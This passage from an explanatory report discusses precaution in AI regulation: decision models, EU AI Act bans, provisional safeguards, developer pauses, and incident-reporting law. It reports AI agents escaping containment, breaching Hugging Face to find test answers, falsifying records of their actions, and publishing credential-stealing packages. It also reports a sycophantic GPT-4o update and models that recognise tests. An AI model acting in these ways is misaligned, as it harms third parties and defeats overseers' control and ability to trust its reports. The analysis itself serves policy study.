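With a ratio of 0.1 and a *d′* of 1, the cut-off is ln(0.1) + 0.5, or −1.80. The regulator stops every system that scores higher, including about 96% of harmless ones, and lets through only about one harmful system in 400.

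The cut-off changes a great deal with the cost of a mistaken go-ahead:

| Cost of a mistaken go-ahead | Ratio | Cut-off | Harmless systems stopped | Harmful systems allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €90 million | 0.1 | −1.80 | 96% | 0.25% |
| €9 million | 1 | 0.50 | 31% | 31% |
| €0.9 million | 10 | 2.80 | 0.25% | 96% |

The cut-off of −1.80 stops 96% of harmless systems, but its mistakes would cost far less than those made under the usual scientific convention. Scientists often set a test so that it raises a false alarm only 5% of the time, whatever the consequences of missing a real harm. At that setting, the regulator would allow 74% of the harmful systems, and its mistakes would cost about €6.7 billion, compared with €891 million at −1.80. Kaivanto therefore describes the precautionary principle as a "patch" for the gap between what scientists count as proof and what governments need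 in order to decide.

### Stop, wait or proceed

In Kaivanto's model, the regulator stops a system without waiting for more evidence when the ratio is so low that hardly any test result would change the decision. It lets a system proceed when the ratio is so high that hardly any result would justify stopping it. In between, it waits and monitors, because more evidence could still justify either decision.

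Where these zones begin depends on the quality of the test and on how close to "hardly any" the regulator wants to be. Kaivanto illustrates this with a tolerance of 0.004, which gives roughly the following limits:

| Discriminability (*d′*) | Stop if the ratio is below | Proceed if the ratio is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 1,500 |

With a *d′* of 1, the example's ratio of 0.1 falls in the wait-and-monitor zone, even though the regulator would stop most systems after testing them. It would stop them all without a test only if a mistaken go-ahead cost at least about €210 million. With a *d′* of 0.2, about €16 million would be enough. Precaution therefore has the most influence when evidence is weakest, because even a moderate difference between the costs of the two mistakes can then determine the decision.

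Kaivanto also uses the model to explain regulatory sandboxes. A small, short trial limits the damage a harmful system can do, which can move the ratio out of the stop zone while the regulator learns more. But if a trial with a tenth of the users has a tenth of both the possible harm and the possible benefit, the ratio stays the same. The trial changes the ratio if harm grows faster than benefit as more people use the system, or if the regulator counts what it learns as part of the benefit.

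### What better evidence changes

A better test separates the two groups of scores more clearly, so it produces fewer mistakes at the same level of caution. With a ratio of 1, raising *d′* from 1 to 2 cuts the rates of mistaken stops and mistaken go-aheads from 31% to 16% each.

With a ratio of 0.1, the better test reduces mistaken stops from 96% to 56%, but mistaken go-aheads rise from 0.25% to 1.6%. The old test was so poor that the regulator had to stop nearly everything. With the better one, it can allow many more harmless systems by accepting slightly more risk, and the total cost of its mistakes falls from €891 million to €646 million.

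The regulator does not have to accept that extra risk. It could keep mistaken go-aheads at 0.25% and still reduce mistaken stops to 79%, or choose a cut-off that reduces both. Better evidence always makes this possible, but the cheapest cut-off may be a different one. People who would be harmed by a mistaken go-ahead might reasonably prefer the safer cut-off, especially if the savings go to others.

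### Where the model fails

The regulator has to know the chance of harm, which may be unknown for a new technology. If only 1% of the systems were harmful, the ratio in the original example would be 1.1, and the regulator would stop 28% of harmless systems instead of 96%. Experts who disagreed over whether the chance was 1% or 10% could therefore use the same test and the same costs, yet some would recommend a policy that allows most harmless systems and others a policy that stops nearly all of them.

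Unlimited losses cause a different problem. If the regulator treats human extinction as an infinite loss, any chance of it makes the ratio zero, and the regulator must stop every system whatever the tests show. But someone could answer that AI might prevent extinction from another cause, which would make a mistaken stop an infinite loss too. The formula then has infinity on both sides and gives no answer, which is Sunstein's objection in mathematical form. Kaivanto's model therefore requires someone to choose finite values for these losses.

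For general-purpose AI models, Kaivanto doubts that anyone can even list the costs. Such a model's users may be careful, careless or criminal, and other companies can build it into products its developer did not foresee. A regulator might still apply the decision model to one use of the AI, such as screening benefit claims, but not to the general-purpose AI model behind it.

People with different interests will also weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. If they stop trusting the science as well, *d′* is zero for them, and evidence no longer affects their decision. Those who think it is worse to go ahead wrongly will want to stop everything, and those who think it is worse to stop wrongly will want to allow everything. Kaivanto suggests that this could polarise the debate over AI even if everybody reasoned consistently.

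Finally, the model treats a small chance of a disaster as equal to a certain loss of the same average size. Sunstein observes that most people, by contrast, would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is only $19.80. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known, and argues that this supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. A regulator could adopt this view by giving large losses extra weight, but it would have to decide how much.

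### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for better evidence can be a sensible precaution, but it can also be an excuse for delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk choosing the wrong measures if they act early and risk serious harm if they wait.

The worked example shows that waiting for more research is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Suppose keeping the systems off the market while the regulator improves its test costs €100,000 per system, including the cost of delay. If the research raised *d′* from 1 to 2, it would save about €245,000 per system by reducing mistakes, so waiting would be worthwhile. If it raised *d′* only to 1.1, it would save about €9,000, and the regulator would do better to decide now. The regulator should therefore consider how much the research is likely to improve its decisions before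 asking for it.

Waiting is riskier if the systems are already in use, because harmful ones keep doing damage while researchers study them, and some of that damage may be permanent. Kaivanto accounts for this by adding the value of keeping options open to the loss from a mistaken approval. A regulator can usually allow a blocked system later, once the evidence improves, but may be unable to undo the harm from a system it allowed too soon. This favours early caution, although less strongly where delay can also do irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies before a useful diagnostic tool arrives.

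AI makes the choice harder because AI systems keep changing while researchers study them. A developer may replace a model several times before researchers finish a two-year study of it, and their findings may not apply to the latest model. Tests may also be less informative if a model can recognise them. In Kaivanto's terms, *d′* could fall while researchers are working to raise it.

Governments and companies can partly avoid the dilemma by choosing precautions that are easy to reverse or that produce evidence themselves. In 2025, several developers added safeguards when tests could not rule out that their models would help people make biological weapons. They could do this before the science was settled, and could relax the safeguards later if better tests showed that the danger was small. More expensive measures need a stronger case, because a company that has given up a product or a country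 that has lost an industry may find it hard to recover.

### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments are not free to wait, because international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though no treaty mentions that risk.

Druzin and colleagues claim that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, and that it covers threats to human existence as well as to the environment. They also invoke the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. Together, the principle and this right would require a state to regulate dangerous AI development before scientists agree on how likely a catastrophe is. The argument relies on the size of the possible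 harm and on experts being unable to dismiss it, without claiming that its probability is high.

Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. The European Commission described it as one in 2000, with particular reference to the environment. In 2003, Sunstein cited scholars who thought it might have become binding custom but acknowledged that opinion was divided. Sunstein also quoted an American official, John Graham, who said the US government supported precautionary approaches but considered a universal precautionary principle "mythical", like a unicorn.

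Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, the duty may not be very demanding. The version of the principle they describe is close to the one in the Rio Declaration, which is the easiest to defend as law because so many governments have accepted similar wording. It would prevent a government from citing scientific uncertainty as its reason for doing nothing about AI, but would leave open whether the government should fund research, license frontier models or stop their development. A state could therefore argue that it had done its duty by choosing the cheapest of these.

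## Precautionary measures in use: bans, cautious classification and pauses

A precaution can be as mild as an extra filter or as strict as a permanent ban. Whoever takes one has to decide how much evidence should trigger it, what drawbacks are tolerable and what would have to change before they lift it.

### Bans

The AI Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament. They cover eight practices. For example, a company may not scrape faces from the internet to build a facial recognition database, or use AI to infer its employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans scoring people on their behaviour in one part of life and treating them badly for it in an unrelated part. The city's tool doesn't do this, but it might if an update marked applicants down for their social media posts.

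The evidence behind these bans varies. The ban on scraping faces to build databases dealt with a known harm, since European authorities had already fined the American company Clearview AI for doing this. The ban on inferring employees' emotions is closer to precaution, because legislators doubted that the technology worked reliably and did not wait for a long record of harm.

Bans can stop useful work, so several of them have exceptions. They are also hard to lift. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the Commission must consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing, but only new legislation can remove a practice. Better test results might not persuade legislators, who considered some of these uses wrong however accurate the software became.

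The EU added a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, in the 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed that amendment on 19 November 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The background to the ban was worldwide outrage early in 2026 over non-consensual nude images made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

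In March, members of the European Parliament proposed adding the ban to the amendment (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May, which the Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The ban applied from 2 December, almost nine months after the Parliament asked for it.

The EU ban on "nudification" apps has three parts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Companies may not sell a system whose purpose is to create nudified images or child sexual abuse material. They also may not sell a system that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent people from creating such material. Deployers may not use AI to create it.

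Legislators added the ban mainly in reaction to widely reported harm. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through the European Parliament, defended it by saying that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". The ban should also prevent future harm, but the evidence of harm was already too strong to call it a precaution.

The part about safety measures is more forward-looking, since it covers a system that nobody has yet used to make such an image. But after Grok, any competent assessor would expect people to try, so the risk is reasonably foreseeable. This part also matters most for general chatbots, because a ban on purpose-built apps alone would have missed Grok, which people use for many other things.

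A provider can avoid this part of the ban by adding safeguards, but lawyers will probably argue about which safeguards are reasonable. If people made a million attempts and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, 1,000 images would still get through. A stricter filter would stop more, but it might also block requests from a medical illustrator or a swimwear shop.

### When tests can't rule out a danger

Developers of frontier models usually want to release them, so they rarely choose a ban. A more common precaution is to treat a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is, and to add the safeguards a dangerous model would need.

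On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters for dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with tighter security against theft. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not established whether the model had crossed its threshold for help with these weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so. The company called these measures precautionary and provisional.

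Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated the model as having High ability in biology, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

These decisions shift the burden of proof. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a developer adds safeguards unless tests show that the model is not dangerous, instead of waiting for tests to show that it is, as under an ordinary rule.

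Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it raises novices' success rate at a laboratory planning task by at least 35 percentage points. The developer recruits 100 volunteers and gives the model to half of them. Their success rate is 25 points higher than that of the others. With so few people, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 45 points. With 1,600 volunteers and the same result, the range would shrink to 20 to 30 points.

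| Volunteers | Plausible gain | Safeguards if somebody must show danger | Safeguards if the developer must rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 to 45 points | No | Yes |
| 1,600 | 20 to 30 points | No | No |

The burden of proof also affects how developers test. If safeguards are required only once someone has shown a danger, a developer can avoid them by running small or weak tests. A developer that has to rule the danger out has a reason to pay for better tests, because weak ones would leave the safeguards in place.

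The strictest version of the precautionary principle would impose a much heavier burden than this and would have prevented Anthropic from releasing Opus 4 at all. The safeguards also hinder some honest users, such as biologists whose questions the filters wrongly refuse. Developers can reduce this problem by giving vetted researchers more freedom. The developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides how sure it needs to be, so it controls how heavy the burden is.

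OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company decided on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have this ability. If the company had waited for certainty, it could have run Astra for up to 25 more days under weaker controls. In principle, a developer can relax such safeguards once better tests rule out the danger.

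That precaution was burdensome because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. In mid-August, OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of Astra's training and test runs to more secure systems. It moved safety research first, which makes sense because delaying that research could also delay the evidence needed to lift the precaution.

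### When a small trial is not a small risk

Regulatory sandboxes, which are trials supervised by a regulator, produce evidence while exposing few people to a system. The EU expects every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original Act required.

Under the Act, authorities do not fine a company that follows its sandbox plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company must still pay for damage to other people. The authority can stop a trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce. After a trial, the authority writes a report that the company can use to help show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

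Some sandboxes mainly relax existing rules. In the United States, the proposed SANDBOX Act would let companies ask for exemptions from federal rules that hinder AI products. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) criticises the bill as a mechanism for "broad federal deregulation". A sandbox trial is a precaution if the product would otherwise go straight into general use, but it can add risk if its main effect is to suspend a rule that protects the public.

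Companies run their own trials by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the middle stage is riskier than the number of users suggests because staff use the model outside its isolated research environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and the systems it runs on. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk.

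Counting users is a poor way to judge whether a trial is safe. A model with one user and access to a power company's controls could do more damage than a chatbot with a million users and no such access. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still in internal tests. A staged release also stops limiting harm once somebody has a copy of the model, because the company can't take that copy back.

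A trial can also be too small to reveal a problem. Suppose the city tries the letter-reading update in a district with 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 write English badly. If the update doubles their rate of wrong flags from 6% to 12%, the city should expect two or three wrong flags among them instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the whole city, with 400 such applicants, the same fault would delay payments to about 24 more people a year. A test on several hundred old letters from people who write English badly would be more informative and delay nobody's payments.

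### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice paused important work on its most capable models in the second half of 2026. It announced the first pause in August, after the July breach at Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking ability. The second pause, in September, followed another escape, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes.

| | Announced in August | September to October |
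|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The July breach, and evidence that Astra might be Critical | A model in training contacted an outside chatbot |
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, tests and use with tools for the most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October |
| What had to change | Stronger isolation of research systems, simulated attacks on them and wider monitoring | Repairs to the gap, followed by checks and simulated attacks |
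| What stayed on hold | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The model that escaped, which OpenAI planned to replace with a fresh run |

OpenAI said in August that its new measures were not only a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is fair, because Astra had not yet been shown to be Critical and OpenAI was acting on a danger it could not rule out. But the breach had also exposed gaps in its defences. Before July, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run that used tools.

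The August pause was also only partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and used them to study how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. A complete stop would have prevented more harm in the short term, but the company could not have collected this evidence.

Under one of the new safeguards described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools were supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were to pause the training run.

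On 20 September a model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff did not end the run by hand until two and a half hours later. OpenAI detected the problem well within its target but took much longer than 30 minutes to stop the run.

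OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September and later said it had begun on the day of the escape. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as AI developed, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

During the pause, OpenAI blocked the escape route with two independent layers, so that it would stay blocked if one failed. It announced broader changes after training had resumed. On 23 October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for each stage of a model's life. According to 日本時事新聞, these include a central system that can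 stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. The output also stops if the central system fails.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop expensive work and fix a specific fault within a couple of weeks. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from its security work but gave no total, so outsiders can't compare the cost with the harm the work may have prevented. The condition for restarting was also vague. OpenAI decided when it was confident enough, and no outside authority had to agree.

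Developers had planned for such decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to stop developing a model if dangerous abilities appeared before adequate safeguards were ready. But a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and if it does stop development, its competitors do not have to.

### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

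Amodei's November 2026 plan would put a different sort of pause into law. Once a developer had a much stronger model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. Because the trigger is a large improvement in ability, the wait would apply even if nothing had gone wrong. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, an investor's newsletter, calls this a "speed limit" and reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

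Such a limit would have the most effect when progress was fastest. Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build each model. A 90-day wait would cut its output from about two models a year to one every nine months. If AI later cut the build time to 30 days, the same wait would cut output from 12 models a year to three. A 14-day wait would still allow about eight.

A fixed 90-day wait could give evaluators time to study a model before it influences its successor, but the wait ends whether or not they have learned anything useful. Amodei also proposes giving the government power to block risky training, which could deal with a model that still looked dangerous after the 90 days. Without that power, a developer could simply plan around the wait.

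In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. One suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. A waiting period is easier to verify, but somebody still has to decide when a model is capable enough to start one.

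Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control. Sacks had already told CBS News in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Trump also said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

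Sacks also objected to a proposed cut-off of 10^25 computing operations, above which a developer would have to follow the safety rules. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the leading models are at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher, so the rules would also cover smaller developers and could give rich laboratories an advantage.

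Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. If complying costs $5 million a year, it takes 5% of a $100 million annual budget but only 0.05% of a $10 billion one. However, raising the cut-off to 10^27 operations could exempt Anthropic, the company that Sacks accuses, since even some of its 2026 models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 to train. Legislators could protect small developers more directly by placing the heaviest duties on companies with high revenues, as California does.

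Anthropic might well gain from the law, but the law could still reduce risk. Legislators should therefore ask what evaluators would do during the 60 to 90 days, and whether foreign competitors would use the time to catch up.

### Resilience instead of restraint

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on controlling how capable models become. They expect AI to improve quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

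Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience to hacking might mean repaired software and backups that attackers can't reach. Resilience to disease might mean early detection and spare hospital capacity. In the city, it might mean an emergency fund that pays applicants within a day if their money is late, whether the tool or an official caused the delay.

Measures such as backups don't depend on predicting which models will be dangerous or on developers cooperating. A backup protects a hospital whether the attacker used an American model, a downloaded Chinese one or no AI. Pauses and classifications, however, work only on developers that follow them.

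However, recovery can't undo every harm. The hospital can restore its records in a week, but that does not help a patient who died because doctors couldn't read them. The city's emergency fund can pay the rent, but not if the applicant has already lost the home. An engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before hospitals and vaccine makers could respond, and people who had lost control of an AI system might have no chance to recover.

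This objection is weaker against measures that work before the damage occurs. If the hospital repairs a flaw before attackers find it, there is nothing to recover from. But repairs take time, and attackers may get the same AI tools before defenders finish. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary, and argues for both better defences and slower development. If a hospital needs 60 days to repair flaws that a new model can find in an hour, delaying the model's release by 90 days would give the hospital enough time, provided that somebody tells it about the flaws.

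In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the ability to regulate AI before they know exactly which rules they will need. This would include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, definitions that officials can update quickly, and staff who can test models before release. Winter and Bullock think that strict precaution could drive AI development to countries with less oversight, and that it gives governments little guidance on what to regulate. They also reject leaving safety to the market.

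Winter and Bullock expect these measures to place only a negligible burden on companies, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. Their plan could stop a dangerous model only if a government was willing to use its new abilities, but it would make later precautions easier to judge. If a developer paused again, officials who already knew how to test its models could check whether it had fixed the problem before it restarted.

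## Responding after release: monitoring, incident reports and liability

Suppose the city installs the letter-reading update after all. Six weeks later, a welfare charity phones to ask why so many of its clients who write poor English are waiting for their money. The city now has to react, and a full reaction has seven steps:

| Step | What the city does |
|---|---|
| Detect | Confirms that the update flags clumsy English |
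| Contain or withdraw | Switches off the update and releases the delayed payments |
| Notify | Tells the applicants, the software company and any authority the law names |
| Investigate | Compares flagged letters with similar ones that got through |
| Repair | Has the company correct the update, then tests it on old letters |
| Compensate | Pays the late fees and interest that applicants owe because of the delay |
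| Revise the assessment | Adds the fault to the risk register, with a test that would catch it |

Containment should usually come before investigation, because the city doesn't need to know why the update fails to switch it off. But the city should save the scores and letters before switching it off, or it may destroy the evidence it needs to find the cause. Organisations can easily neglect the last two steps, because by then the fault has gone and staff have other work.

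### Why speed matters

If a chatbot gives one harmful answer in every 1,000 uses and people use it a million times a day, it gives 1,000 harmful answers a day. If the company takes ten days to withdraw it instead of one, users receive 10,000 harmful answers instead of 1,000.

Most of those ten days may pass before anybody notices the problem. If detection takes nine days and withdrawal takes one, halving the withdrawal time prevents 500 harmful answers, while halving the detection time prevents 4,500.

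Random checks are a slow way to detect rare harms. If staff read one answer in every 1,000, on average about 1,000 harmful answers will have gone out by the time they see the first, however rare the harm is. In a system that gives a million answers a day, that takes about a day if one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and about 100 days if one in 100,000 is. Staff can detect harms sooner by reading more of the answers most likely to do damage, such as those about medicines, and by making it easy for users to complain.

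A fast response doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic, or if people have already downloaded the model and can keep using it. It also can't help people who have already been harmed, such as a tenant who lost a home before the charity phoned. A hasty withdrawal can also do harm. If the city switched off the whole tool without enough trained officials to replace it, all 20,000 applicants might have to wait.

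### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, by Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), reports that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

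The update had done well in most checks before release. OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and people seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model warned that this one "felt" slightly off, although they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to their unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

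The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the update's sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it uses the same kind of ratings to judge A/B tests. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test too. OpenAI also thinks several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

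OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days from the start of the release.

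OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them exactly and the A/B test looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI reacted fairly well and was frank about having overruled its testers. Its account covers every step in the table except compensation. OpenAI would have struggled to know whom to compensate, because it would have had to find the people who acted on the model's bad advice and work out what they would have done without it.

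### What companies have to report

The AI Act has separate reporting duties for systems and for models. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, the provider of a tool like the city's will have to report serious incidents to a national authority. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Both duties use the same definition, under which an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

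- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A three-week delay in paying a benefit is not on the list. But the gap in wrong flags, 18% in one group and 3% in the other, could count as a breach of fundamental rights if it broke discrimination law. Nobody could see that gap from a single late payment, so the duty to report depends on somebody having compared the groups.

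*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that legislators wrote this definition for systems. They added the rules on models after the release of ChatGPT and did not adapt the definition. The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The code of practice has similar wording, but neither document is binding.

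California's law on frontier models, known as SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident". The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has four categories:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk results in harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
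3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report can be brief, giving the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

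LawAI criticises the first three categories for applying only after physical harm has occurred. This is slightly overstated for the second category, which also covers $1 billion of damage, including damage to intangible property. But if a foreign state stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless somebody was hurt.

The public can't obtain these reports through records requests, and companies may remove what they call trade secrets even from the copies that legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary that leaves out names.

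### How the laws handled the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and breached Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They gained access to five customer datasets.

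OpenAI did not detect the attack itself. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. A 15-day or even a 24-hour reporting deadline is not much use if the developer doesn't know about the incident, because the deadline runs only from discovery.

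SB 53 did not require a report. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died or been injured. Some agents had falsified records of what they were doing, which seems to fit the fourth category, but OpenAI would first have had to conclude that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and developers can easily disagree about that. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it is not publicly known whether the model mainly responsible was.

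OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the AI Act clearly required it to. The agents did no physical damage, and lawyers generally take "property" in the Act's definition of a serious incident to mean physical objects. Any duty to report therefore depends on the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and on reading "cybersecurity breach" to include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

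The Act also may not apply to a model that never reaches the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model behind most of the attack. But OpenAI publicly released a second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that this second model's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident.

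Companies don't always interpret their reporting duties broadly. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office.

The EU learned more through its law than California did through SB 53. Uuk reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

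California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Until the inquiry, OpenAI alone decided which incidents the state would hear about. The count does not show how serious each incident was, and some may have been trivial.

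### Should companies report more?

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines such incidents narrowly, as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

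LawAI would go further by requiring developers to report certain events even if they caused no harm, including the theft of an unreleased model's weights, a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, and a model evading its developer's controls. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, however much computing power it used to train them. Developers would also report near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but didn't.

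The two proposals differ on cases where agents escape from a test but an engineer stops them before they reach anyone else's systems. OpenAI's definition might not cover such an escape, because it affects no third party. LawAI's definition would cover it, and regulators could learn nearly as much from the incident as from a successful attack. Such events are also easier to identify than a "materially increased" risk, so developers would have less room to argue that they did not have to report them.

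Broader reporting can burden smaller companies behind the frontier, which the legislators who passed SB 53 wanted to avoid. A detailed report can also help attackers if it describes a weakness that the developer has not yet repaired. And the developer that monitors its models best will find the most incidents, so it may seem more dangerous than a rival that barely monitors its own.

A regulator can also receive more reports than it can read. Suppose its staff can examine 1,000 reports a year. Under a narrow reporting rule, they receive 100 reports and find all 20 that reveal something important. A broad rule brings in 10,000, of which 60 are important, but if the staff choose 1,000 at random, they will find only about six of those. The broad rule helps only if they can pick out the important reports quickly, for example from the answers to a few standard questions about what the model did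 and whether it got past a control.

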